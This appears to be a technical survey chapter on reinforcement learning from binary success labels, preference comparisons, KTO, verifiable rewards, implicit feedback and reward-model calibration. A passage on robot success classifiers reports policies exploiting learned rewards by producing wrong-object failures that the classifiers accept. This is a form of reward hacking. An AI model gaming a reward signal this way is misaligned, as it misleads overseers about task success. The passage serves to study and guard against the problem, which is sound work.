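With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about ten quadrillion possible trajectories, so a computer can't consider every history separately. Chatterji and colleagues make the problem manageable with two assumptions. The first is that a trajectory's features are sums of the features of its steps, so the past matters only through a few running totals. The second, explorability, is that features from different steps are orthogonal and that, for every direction in feature space, some policy moves the average features at least ω along it.

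The algorithm also needs a confidence width that it can add up step by step, so it replaces the width of the whole trajectory with the sum of the widths of its steps. This sum is never smaller than the original width, so the policy remains optimistic. Explorability keeps the sum from being much larger, as long as the learner keeps collecting varied data. The learner therefore first builds a mixture of exploratory policies, then uses it in episode t with probability 1/t^(1/3).

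The program then plans backwards from the last step. For each state, it stores a table of the best action for every combination of three rounded running totals: the score, the widths and the transition bonuses. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the tables are enormous. With ten steps and an allowed error of 0.1, even totals between −1 and 1 need 12,000 grid points each, which makes 1.7 trillion entries per state at every step.

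Constant exploration also raises the regret from √N to N^(2/3). Out of a million episodes, the learner uses about 15,000 to explore, whereas √N is 1,000.

### Using the bits to recover the reward

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) avoids the planning problem by changing the goal. It assumes that each step has a hidden reward and that the binary label depends on the sum of these rewards through the logistic function. The learner estimates the rewards from the labels and then maximizes their expected sum. Some Markovian policy always achieves this maximum, and standard planning algorithms can find it.

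Their algorithm, SegBiTS, fits the rewards with a regularized logistic loss, as Chatterji and colleagues do. It then adds random normal noise to the fitted rewards instead of a confidence width, with more noise where there is less data, and follows the best policy for the noisy rewards. With this technique, known as Thompson sampling, the learner occasionally tries an unfamiliar action because the noise makes it look good. The method is easy to compute and its regret grows as √N, but this regret measures lost reward, so it isn't comparable with regret measured in lost successes.

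The right goal depends on what the label means. If a robot has to tighten a bolt, success is the purpose of the task, but a policy that maximizes the expected score could choose the gamble, which succeeds 75 percent of the time, over the option with a guaranteed score, which succeeds 88 percent of the time. If passengers rate a car ride with a thumbs up or down, the label is a rough measure of comfort, and the total score may be the better target.

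### Labels on segments

Du and colleagues also let the judge give more than one bit per episode. They divide the H steps into m equal segments, and the judge labels each one. For example, a driving instructor might rate an intersection, a stretch of reversing and the parking separately. The probability that a segment gets a positive label is σ(total reward of the segment).

They compare this with summed feedback, in which the learner sees each segment's total reward plus noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) had studied summed feedback with one total per episode. It estimated the rewards by least squares and proved that regret grows as √N.

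Shorter segments make estimates from binary labels much more accurate, but barely help with summed feedback. The table illustrates this with the approximate standard error of the estimated total after 10,000 episodes. Each episode has 100 steps worth 0.5 each, so the true total is 50. Summed feedback is assumed to have noise of standard deviation 1 at every step.

| Segments | Score of each segment | Chance of a positive label | Standard error, binary | Standard error, summed |
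|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | nearly 100% | 720 million | 0.10 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 92% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.21 | 0.10 |

With one bit per episode, all 10,000 labels would almost certainly be positive, and they would look the same if the total were 40. Dividing the episode into segments moves the labels to the steep part of the logistic curve. Past about 50 segments, the estimate gets slightly worse because each bit is noisy and describes a smaller piece of the total. With sums, the noise comes from the steps, so the way the developer divides an episode doesn't change its total noise.

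The regret bounds follow the same pattern. For binary labels, Du and colleagues' bound contains the factor exp(H × r_max/(2m)), where r_max is the largest reward per step. In the table's example, this factor is 72 billion with one segment and 3.5 with twenty. For sums, their bound grows as √(HN) and depends only logarithmically on m.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend these results from small tables of states to rewards that are weighted sums of d features. They also prove that with binary labels no algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than

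exp( H × r_max/(2m) ) × d√(mN).

Their proof constructs environments where every segment scores close to the maximum, so almost all labels are positive whatever the learner does. The exponential factor therefore comes from the labels, not from a weakness in the algorithms. The expression also contains √m, which is consistent with the slight rise at the bottom of the table. The product of its two factors is smallest when the largest possible segment score is about 1.

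Both groups tested their algorithms on small simulated problems. Du and colleagues used 100-step episodes and found that regret grew very rapidly as they reduced the number of segments from 20 to 1. Liu, Wang and colleagues used 24-step episodes with rewards of at most 0.1 per step, and report that regret fell substantially as the number of segments rose from 1 to 24. This drop is harder to attribute to the curve, because a whole episode could score at most 2.4, and the calculation behind the table would favor one or two segments. Part of the improvement may come from the algorithm, since its exploration noise includes a factor that shrinks roughly as 1/m².

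More segments also mean more work for the judge. If labels are scarce and episodes are easy to collect, the best segments are longer, with a score of about 2.4 and a 92 percent chance of a positive label, the same probability as for the most informative comparison about a single weight.

The segments should normally be about equally long. Suppose an episode with a total score of 10 is divided into two segments. The regret bound depends on the square root of a sum, which adds up one over the slope of the logistic function at each segment's score. The sum is 301 if the segments score 5 each and 2,992 if they score 2 and 8, so the uneven division roughly triples the bound. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that equal lengths minimize the main term of their bound, but leave open whether adapting the segments to what happened in the episode could improve on this.

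The model also makes the doubtful prediction that judges will give positive labels more often to longer clips of equally good behavior. If every step is worth 0.5, a one-step clip gets a positive label 62 percent of the time and a ten-step clip gets one 99 percent of the time. People may instead judge the average quality of a clip, in which case shortening it would not move the labels toward the steep part of the curve. The simulations can't show which is right because their labels came from the model.

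### More than two levels

A judge could also grade a whole episode from 0 to K − 1. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, give each grade i its own weight vector wᵢ and set

P(grade i) = exp(wᵢ · φ(τ)) / sum over all grades j of exp(wⱼ · φ(τ)).

With two grades, this is the logistic model with weights w₁ − w₀. The learner maximizes the expected grade, which treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal in value to the step from 1 to 2. If 0 means a crash, 1 a slow delivery and 2 a fast one, a policy that always delivers slowly has the same expected grade as one that crashes half the time and delivers fast the other half. A developer who doesn't consider these policies equally good would have to assign the grades different values.

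Elahi and colleagues prove that regret grows as √N when the learner already knows how its actions affect the environment. Their proof assumes that a matrix of feature differences is invertible, but it never is, because adding the same vector to every wᵢ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fixing one grade's weights at zero removes this ambiguity. The bound also contains a factor of exp(8B), which is about 3,000 at B = 1 and 9 million at B = 2. In their experiments, they replaced the theoretical confidence width with one proportional to 1/√n after n episodes.

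As with binary labels, the best policy may depend on the history. In practice, Elahi and colleagues search only Markovian policies and train them with methods such as REINFORCE. This was enough to learn good behavior in their grid-world simulations.

### Safety labels with their own link

A success label can also indicate whether behavior meets a minimum standard. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmlessness above a threshold b. Judges compare pairs of trajectories for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. They also label single trajectories as harmless or harmful, with

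P(harmless) = σ_c( U(τ) − b ),

where U(τ) is the trajectory's total harmlessness, with later steps counting for less. Each of the three kinds of label has its own link function, which must be known and increasing but need not be logistic.

Comparisons can't replace the label on a single trajectory, since the more harmless of two trajectories may still fall short of the standard. Liu, Kline and Wei interpret the label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory on the safety boundary. Inverting the link function turns the frequency of harmless labels into an estimate of U(τ). The algorithm gives safety more weight when the policy's average falls below b and less when it exceeds b.

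A policy can also satisfy a constraint on its average score while often producing trajectories that judges would call harmful. Suppose half of a policy's trajectories score 5 points above the boundary and half score 4 points below it. The average is half a point above the boundary, so the policy satisfies the constraint, but judges would call the worse half harmless only 2 percent of the time. A developer who wants few harmful episodes should therefore constrain the probability of harm instead of the average score.

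### Success classifiers for robots

Robots need many thousands of attempts to learn a task, too many for a person to label. Several recent systems therefore train a classifier on labelled attempts and use its predictions as the success labels during reinforcement learning.

*PAKT* (2026) describes a robot that learns four assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and a memory module. Each task has its own classifier, because success looks different in each. The classifier takes images from a camera on the robot's wrist, and a pretrained image network with fixed weights turns them into features. A small trainable network then computes a score f, and the robot receives

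reward = 1 if σ(f) > 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

This is the logistic success model with learned features, except that the reward no longer depends on the probability once it has passed the threshold. A threshold of 0.85 makes sense if the probabilities are accurate and a false success is about six times as bad as a missed one (0.85/0.15 = 5.7).

*GroundedDream* (2026) trains a robot's policy inside a world model, a neural network that generates videos of what would happen if the robot took certain actions. At the end of each video, a success classifier decides whether the attempt succeeded. For each of four real tasks, the researchers collected 80 attempts by the robot's initial policy and used 50 to train the classifier, 15 to set its threshold and 15 to test it. Fifteen tests are very few, since a classifier that is right only 82 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of judging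 all of them correctly.

The evidence from simulation is better. The researchers trained each simulator classifier on 2,000 attempts and set its threshold with 500 more. On 500 held-out videos from one set of simulated tasks, the results were:

| Actual outcome | Classified as success | Classified as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 268 | 8 |
| Failure | 24 | 200 |

The classifier was right 93.6 percent of the time, but it accepted 11 percent of failures while rejecting only 3 percent of successes. It therefore overestimated the success rate by 3.2 percentage points. The reported performance of the final policies doesn't include this error, because the researchers measured that performance by running the policies in the simulator or on the robot.

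Training a policy against the classifier can make such errors more common, because the policy is rewarded for whichever kinds of failure the classifier accepts. The 11 percent is an average over the failures in the test videos. *CriticHack* (2026) measured this effect with two general-purpose reward models for robots, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, on a simulated drawer task. Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1 percent. Training with either reward model raised both rates. Training on the simulator's record of actual completion raised success at least as much but left wrong-object failures unchanged, so the learned rewards caused the increase in those failures.

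*Robometer* (2026), which introduced the first of these models, had already reported part of this weakness. It found that RoboReward often gives the highest score in cluttered scenes when the robot handles the wrong object. The Robometer model predicts the probability of success and ends the episode when this exceeds 0.6. In the paper's single-stage experiments, the robot received −1 for every step until success, so a false detection of success also stopped the penalties.

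Standard accuracy tests can miss this problem. *TOPReward* (2026) tested success detection on 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 93 percent of the time. A general vision-language model with no training on success labels reached 96.5 percent, using the probabilities it assigned to words such as "yes" and "no". Both results come from a fixed collection of attempts, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

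A penalty for moving away from the initial policy might not help either. In the *CriticHack* experiments, the policies trained with Robometer ended up about as far from their starting point as policies trained with rewards that did not increase wrong-object failures. Developers would do better to check a sample of accepted attempts throughout training and add the wrongly accepted ones to the classifier's training data as failures.

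## Can labels on single answers replace comparisons?

When a user clicks thumbs up under a chatbot's reply, the click labels that reply a success without comparing it to another. Apps collect such labels during ordinary use, and programs produce them by checking a mathematical answer or running code. Language models trained on single labels have performed about as well as models trained on comparisons, and sometimes better. Single labels can also show whether an answer is good at all, but they depend more on who gives them and when than comparisons do.

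### The KTO objective

DPO needs two answers to each prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to single answers that people have marked desirable or undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

The implied reward is the one DPO uses, without the factor β:

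r(x, y) = log( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ).

An answer that has become 20 times as likely has a reward of 3. KTO compares this reward with a reference point z₀, which is the average of r over the policy's own answers. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The loss for one label is

desirable answer: λ_D × [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ]

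undesirable answer: λ_U × [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ) ].

The coefficient β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable answers. With r = 3, z₀ = 1, β = 0.1 and both weights at 1, the loss is 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.45 if the answer is desirable and σ(0.2) = 0.55 if it is undesirable.

DPO uses the rejected answer as the reference point, while KTO uses z₀. Computing z₀ exactly is slow, because the policy would have to generate new answers throughout training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. Training treats z₀ as a constant, so it only determines where each example lies on the curve. If the model raises the probability of good answers by drifting far from the reference model, z₀ rises too and r − z₀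 hardly improves.

The weights can compensate for having more labels of one kind than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that λ_D times the number of desirable examples be 1 to 1.5 times as large as λ_U times the number of undesirable ones. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, λ_U could be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding bad answers matters more.

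### How KTO differs from a logistic likelihood

Suppose σ(β(r − z₀)) is the probability that a person finds the answer desirable. The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the observed label's probability, while KTO's loss, with both weights at 1, is one minus that probability. KTO therefore maximizes the average probability of the observed labels, which Lambert distinguishes from maximum likelihood. The table compares the two losses and the sizes of their slopes for a desirable answer.

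| β(r − z₀) | Logistic loss | Logistic slope | KTO loss | KTO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 2.1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A label that strongly contradicts the model has nearly the maximum influence under the logistic loss and almost none under KTO. Like the lapse model, KTO therefore limits the harm from mistaken labels, but it may also ignore correct labels on difficult examples.

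The two losses also aim at different scores. If 70 percent of users approve of an answer, the logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probability p is 0.7. KTO's average loss is

0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p = 0.7 − 0.4p,

which keeps falling until p reaches 1. KTO's implied reward is therefore not an estimate of the log-odds of approval. With equal weights, KTO pushes up any answer that most users like and pushes down the rest. In general the dividing line is an approval rate of λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U), so doubling λ_D moves it from one half to one third.

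Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as an advantage when people disagree with one another. Suppose 60 percent prefer A to B, but the reference model is twice as likely to produce B as A. With β = 1, DPO's ideal policy multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, which still leaves B more likely. KTO, by contrast, keeps raising A relative to B. However, a developer who trusts the reference model may prefer DPO's result, since the purpose of β is to keep the policy close to that model.

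### KTO in experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons. For KTO, they labeled every winning answer desirable and every losing answer undesirable. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 39.0% | 46.3% |
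| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with the logistic loss | 42.5% | 43.2% |

The last row changes only the shape of KTO's loss, and most of the advantage over DPO disappears. The effect was much smaller on tests of general knowledge and programming, where the two versions of KTO differed by 0.3 points. The results also depended on the weights. Lowering λ_D from 1 to 0.5 cut accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard to 30.5 percent.

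KTO doesn't seem to need data that began as pairs. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90 percent of the desirable answers and raised λ_D to compensate. They recommend KTO when the labels are already binary or very unbalanced, and DPO when comparisons are clean and consistent, because KTO may underfit such data. These experiments used 2024 methods and models of at most 30 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how KTO compares with current training methods.

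### Rewards from correctness checks

When a program can check answers, developers can use its result as the reward without fitting a reward function. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and each earns 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and makes answers that then score above zero more likely. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct answers get 0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25.

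After 100 training steps, accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2 to 76.9 percent. Training on random rewards gave 72.8 percent, a change within the noise, so the improvement came from the labels and not from the training procedure alone.

Subtracting the average effectively turns the success labels back into comparisons within the group. The method does not use the level of the reward, and it learns nothing when all eight answers are right or all are wrong. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 training problems.

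### A classifier for wins and losses

Comparisons can also be split into separately labeled answers to train an ordinary classifier. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, label each answer 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost, then ignore which answers were compared with each other. They train a classifier to predict how likely an answer is to win and use its log-odds as the reward. This works with any standard classifier, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires one that scores both answers and subtracts one score from the other.

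The resulting scores are on a different scale. Suppose answers A and B have true scores of 2 and 0, and each is compared with opponents that score 2 or 0 equally often. A wins 69 percent of its comparisons and B wins 31 percent, so the classifier's scores are 0.8 and −0.8. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 2 to 1.6. Unlike a thumbs up, a win also doesn't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms, because a poor answer often wins if its opponents are worse.

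Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using answers from six language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model provided the true scores and acted as the annotator, choosing the better answer with probability σ(β × score gap), where β here measures the annotator's reliability. The researchers varied β so that between 5 and 38 percent of the labels were wrong. They then used each learned reward to pick the best of 500 answers to each new prompt, and measured that answer's true score.

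The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley–Terry model, and their performance fell less as labeling errors increased, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. The annotator's errors followed the logistic formula, so a wrong link function can't explain why the Bradley–Terry model did worse in the other cases. The difference more likely reflects how the models learn from limited data. The ranking might change with larger datasets or with reward models that also train the underlying language model, whose features were fixed in these experiments.

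Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons between answers to different prompts. These substantially improved the learned rewards, mainly when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in score, so the simulated annotator made fewer mistakes. Comparing answers to different prompts, such as a poem and a proof, may be harder for a person than for a reward model.

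### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict preference probabilities at all. It only needs order consistency, which means that for any two answers A and B,

( learned r(A) − learned r(B) ) × ( true r(A) − true r(B) ) > 0.

Any increasing transformation of the true reward satisfies this condition. Picking the highest-scoring of 500 answers gives the same result under every such transformation, so a developer who uses the reward only in this way doesn't need to know the size of the gaps between rewards.

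They also prove that a model that agrees with enough of the annotators' labels must agree with the true order. The guarantee is weak when labels are noisy, because no model can agree with more labels than the annotators get right on average. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, the theorem guarantees at most about 11 percent agreement with the true order, less than the 50 percent that guessing would give. The experiments therefore give much better evidence than the theorem does that order consistency is achievable.

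Training with a penalty for moving away from a reference model depends on the differences between rewards, not just their order. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference model and β = 1. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the ideal policy chooses the best answer 67 percent of the time. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 10, it does so 99.98 percent of the time, even though the order is the same. Order consistency also isn't enough to determine when a chatbot's best available answer is too poor to show. Selecting the best of 500 answers can't test for either problem.

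### Feedback that users volunteer

Few users rate answers without being asked. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that 1 to 3 percent give feedback such as a thumbs up or down. If annoyed users click more readily than satisfied ones, the share of thumbs down overstates how often answers are bad. KTO's weights can rebalance the totals of thumbs up and thumbs down but can't correct for users rating some kinds of answer more often than others.

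Users also react to an answer in their next message. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82 percent expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive.

Peng and colleagues turned such messages into 186,000 labels with four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. To find more positive examples, they counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement. Their reward model predicts the probabilities that the label is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reward is one plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected level.

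The 8-billion-parameter version resisted superficial features such as length and style better than several reward models trained on comparisons. It chose correctly in 69.7 percent of the hard cases on a benchmark called RM-Bench, compared with 62.8 percent for the best of the comparison-trained models. On the older RewardBench it scored 86.0 percent, compared with the leader's 95.1. The models were built on different language models, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the labels alone. In a more controlled test, drawing the same number of labels from ten times as many users consistently improved the reward model.

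A few biased labels had a large effect. Users sometimes complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels from such complaints, about 0.3 percent of the data. Without the correction, the 4-billion-parameter model preferred the proper refusal in 28.5 percent of test cases instead of 90.4 percent. Its accuracy on harmless requests that deserved an answer rose from 72 to 97 percent, so training on the uncorrected complaints had made it favor answering almost everything.

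### What silence means

Apps can also record whether users copy or share an answer, which requires no effort from them. But a user who doesn't copy an answer may dislike it, or may simply have no reason to copy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe this with two hidden factors:

Y = Y* × T.

Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, Y* is 1 if the user likes it, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on liking it. For a given prompt and answer, let p be the probability that Y* = 1 and t the probability that T = 1. If Y* and T are independent given the prompt and answer, the probability of a copy is p × t.

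Suppose users like 60 percent of answers in both factual questions and casual chat, but t is 0.8 for factual questions and 0.1 for chat. They would then copy 48 percent of the factual answers and 6 percent of the chat answers. A classifier that treats every uncopied answer as bad would estimate that chat answers are one-eighth as likely to be good as factual ones.

The correction replaces this false negative label with the probability that the user liked the answer despite not copying it:

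P(liked, given no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

The corrected label for an answer that wasn't copied is 0.23 for factual answers and 0.57 for chat answers, where not copying is only weak evidence of dislike. A copied answer keeps the label 1. The average label for chat is then 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.57 = 0.60, the true approval rate. The system estimates p and t with two small neural networks. At each step, it uses their current estimates to compute the corrected labels, then trains both networks on those labels with the logistic loss.

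Wang and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is right on average if these estimated probabilities are right. This is hard to ensure because a developer can learn only the product of p and t from the copies. If the system starts from p = 0.1 and t = 0.6 for chat, it also predicts 6 percent copies. Its corrected labels then average 0.1, so training does not push the estimate away from that value. To separate p and t, a developer needs other information, such as a survey asking some silent users whether they liked the answer.

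To imitate users who don't act, Wang and colleagues hid some of the positive labels in three datasets with known ratings. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in true preferences that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best other method | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

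On all three datasets, the two-factor correction predicted preferences much better than treating silence as dislike, but it beat the best other method by a smaller margin. Because the researchers simulated the users' inaction, the table doesn't show how well the method separates liking from acting in real use. The model also assumes that users copy only answers they like, which is wrong if someone copies a mistake to complain about it.

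### Lenient and strict judges

Asking everyone for a rating avoids the problem of silence, but people use rating scales differently. We can describe this by adding a leniency term c to the success model, so that a judge approves an answer with score r with probability σ(r + c). A lenient judge with c = 1 approves an answer with score 0 about 73 percent of the time. A strict judge with c = −1 approves a better answer, with score 1, only half the time. If each judge compares two answers instead, c cancels because it is added to both scores.

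Comparisons are more informative about a score gap even when leniency doesn't vary. Suppose two answers each have an even chance of approval and judges are equally noisy in both tasks. Matching the precision of 100 comparisons takes 200 success labels on each answer, or 400 in total. Single labels are therefore the better choice only if they are much cheaper to collect, or if the developer also needs the level of the scores.

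Chang and colleagues found that single ratings can be uninformative. They recorded the mouse and eye movements of paid workers who questioned chatbots about topics of their choice. In some tasks, the workers saw one answer at a time and rated it from 1 to 5. A model that used the mouse and eye movements and the lengths of the question and answer explained only about 5 percent of the variation in ratings. Some workers seemed to give higher scores than others, and workers rarely changed their score during a conversation.

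The researchers therefore asked whether each answer was better than the previous one. Workers favored the current answer 70 percent of the time, which may reflect its position more than its quality. Side-by-side comparisons were also hard to predict: reward models that saw only the text were right about 55 percent of the time, and adding mouse and eye movements to the text lengths raised this to 64 percent. Part of the difficulty came from the task, because the chatbots made few obvious errors on topics the workers didn't know well. Ratings might be more informative for answers that vary more in quality.

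### Can a score be read as a probability?

A success model predicts the probability that an answer is good. Applying σ to the score of a reward model trained on comparisons does not give this probability, because such scores have no fixed zero. Agnihotri and Kapoor took a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million comparisons and used it to score answers to problems with known solutions. On average σ(r) was 0.90, but only 47 percent of the answers were correct.

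Platt scaling corrects the scores with a small set of answers that someone has checked. It fits two numbers, a and b, in

P(correct) = σ( a × r + b ),

by maximum likelihood. This is a logistic regression with the score as its only feature. The constant b sets the zero and a sets the unit, which a comparison-trained model takes from the noise in people's preferences. With a = 0.5 and b = −1.2, for example, a score of 2.2 means a 48 percent chance of being correct instead of 90 percent. As long as a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same. A developer can therefore learn the order from comparisons and use far fewer success labels to set the scale.

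To measure calibration, researchers usually sort predictions into bins and compare each bin's average prediction with the share of correct answers in it. The expected calibration error is

sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × | average prediction − share correct |.

Suppose a model gives the 60 answers in one bin an average probability of 0.9, and 45 are correct. It gives the 40 answers in the other bin an average of 0.3, and 12 are correct. The first average is off by 0.15 and the second is exact. The first bin holds 60% of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The raw Skywork scores had a calibration error of 0.455.

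A low calibration error doesn't make a reward useful. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.47 has no calibration error if 47 percent are correct, but it doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). Predicting 0.47 every time gives a Brier score of 0.249. After Platt scaling on 100 labels, the Skywork model scored 0.217, so it recognized correct answers only modestly well. A 27-billion-parameter model that answers the question "is this correct?" directly scored 0.184. The authors' company built this second model. The Skywork model did better on two benchmarks made of preference pairs, which resemble the data Skywork was trained on.

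Comparison-trained models can still be calibrated about which answer is best, because that doesn't depend on where the reward scale's zero is. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on sets of four answers from RewardBench 2. They calculated each answer's chance of being best by dividing its exp(r) by the sum of exp(r) for all four. Better-calibrated models tended to choose the best answer more often. The link was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, where a small mistake can make an otherwise good answer wrong.

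### Does calibration help training, and does it last?

Agnihotri and Kapoor used their company's model as the reward in the GRPO experiment, after Platt scaling on 1,024 checked answers from other language models. This judge had no access to the answer key, but the model trained with it reached 76.8 percent on MATH500, compared with 76.9 percent for training with the key. A second judge, built on the same underlying language model, had almost twice the calibration error during training, 0.141 against 0.074. The model trained with that judge reached 75.5 percent, a difference too small to separate from noise. Calibration may have mattered so little because GRPO subtracts the group average, so an error that raises all eight rewards equally has no effect.

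Calibration matters more when a developer sets a threshold, as in the robot experiments, where an attempt counted as successful if it scored above 0.85. But a Platt fit can become inaccurate when the mix of answers changes. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original model mostly failed, their reward predicted that 28 percent of answers were correct, but 17 percent were.

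Part of the reason is that b depends on the share of correct answers in the calibration data, which was 36 percent. If only 17 percent of new answers are correct, and the scores of correct and incorrect answers are each distributed as before, every predicted log-odds should fall by about 1, so a prediction of 50 percent should become 27 percent. This doesn't change the order of the answers, but a threshold set on the old data would accept too many wrong ones.

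Code was also a problem, probably because the judge read the programs without running them. When the judge gave a program more than a 90 percent chance of passing its tests before Platt scaling, the program passed only 74 percent of the time. Refitting a and b on 100 checked programs reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090, but no values of a and b can reveal a bug that the judge missed.

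## Do people choose as the model says?

Researchers who fit a reward model to comparisons of clips usually assume that people score each clip by the sum of its rewards, and that a logistic curve turns the difference between two scores into the probability of choosing one clip over the other. These assumptions need separate tests because changing the curve can't correct a wrong score. Experiments have found clear evidence against the sum of rewards as the score. The logistic curve is much harder to test because the most similar alternative makes nearly the same predictions.

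### Rewards in the clip or quality of the decisions

The sum of the rewards in a clip is called its partial return. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also care where a clip starts and where it leads. They propose regret as the score instead, which is the reward that the actions in the clip gave up compared with the best possible behavior. Let V(s) be the most reward that anyone could still collect from state s. If every action has a certain outcome, then

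regret = V(start) − ( partial return + V(end) )

P(A preferred to B) = σ( regret of B − regret of A ).

Consider a task in which every step costs one point until the agent reaches a goal. Clips A and B both start five steps from the goal and last two steps. A ends three steps from the goal and B ends seven steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and B's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model gives A a 98 percent chance.

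The models can also predict opposite preferences. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

When outcomes depend on luck, regret compares the average result of the action taken with the average result of the best action. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it has regret if buying the ticket was a bad bet. The regret model therefore assumes that judges can recognize good decisions and will favor them even when they turn out badly.

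The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no luck. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the difference also largely disappears in most language-model training, where people compare single replies. The difference matters most for clips cut from longer activities, such as a robot's work or a game.

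### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who learned to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the episode. Each move subtracted one point on ordinary road and two on brick, while coins added one point and roadblocks subtracted one. The instructions expressed these points in dollars. Because the researchers had taught the subjects the reward function, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip.

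Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers collected data from 143 people and kept 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. They excluded 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one.

The table shows the average logistic loss on answers held out from fitting. The last column converts this loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the subjects' answers.

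| Model | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Logistic-linear | 0.548 | 58% |

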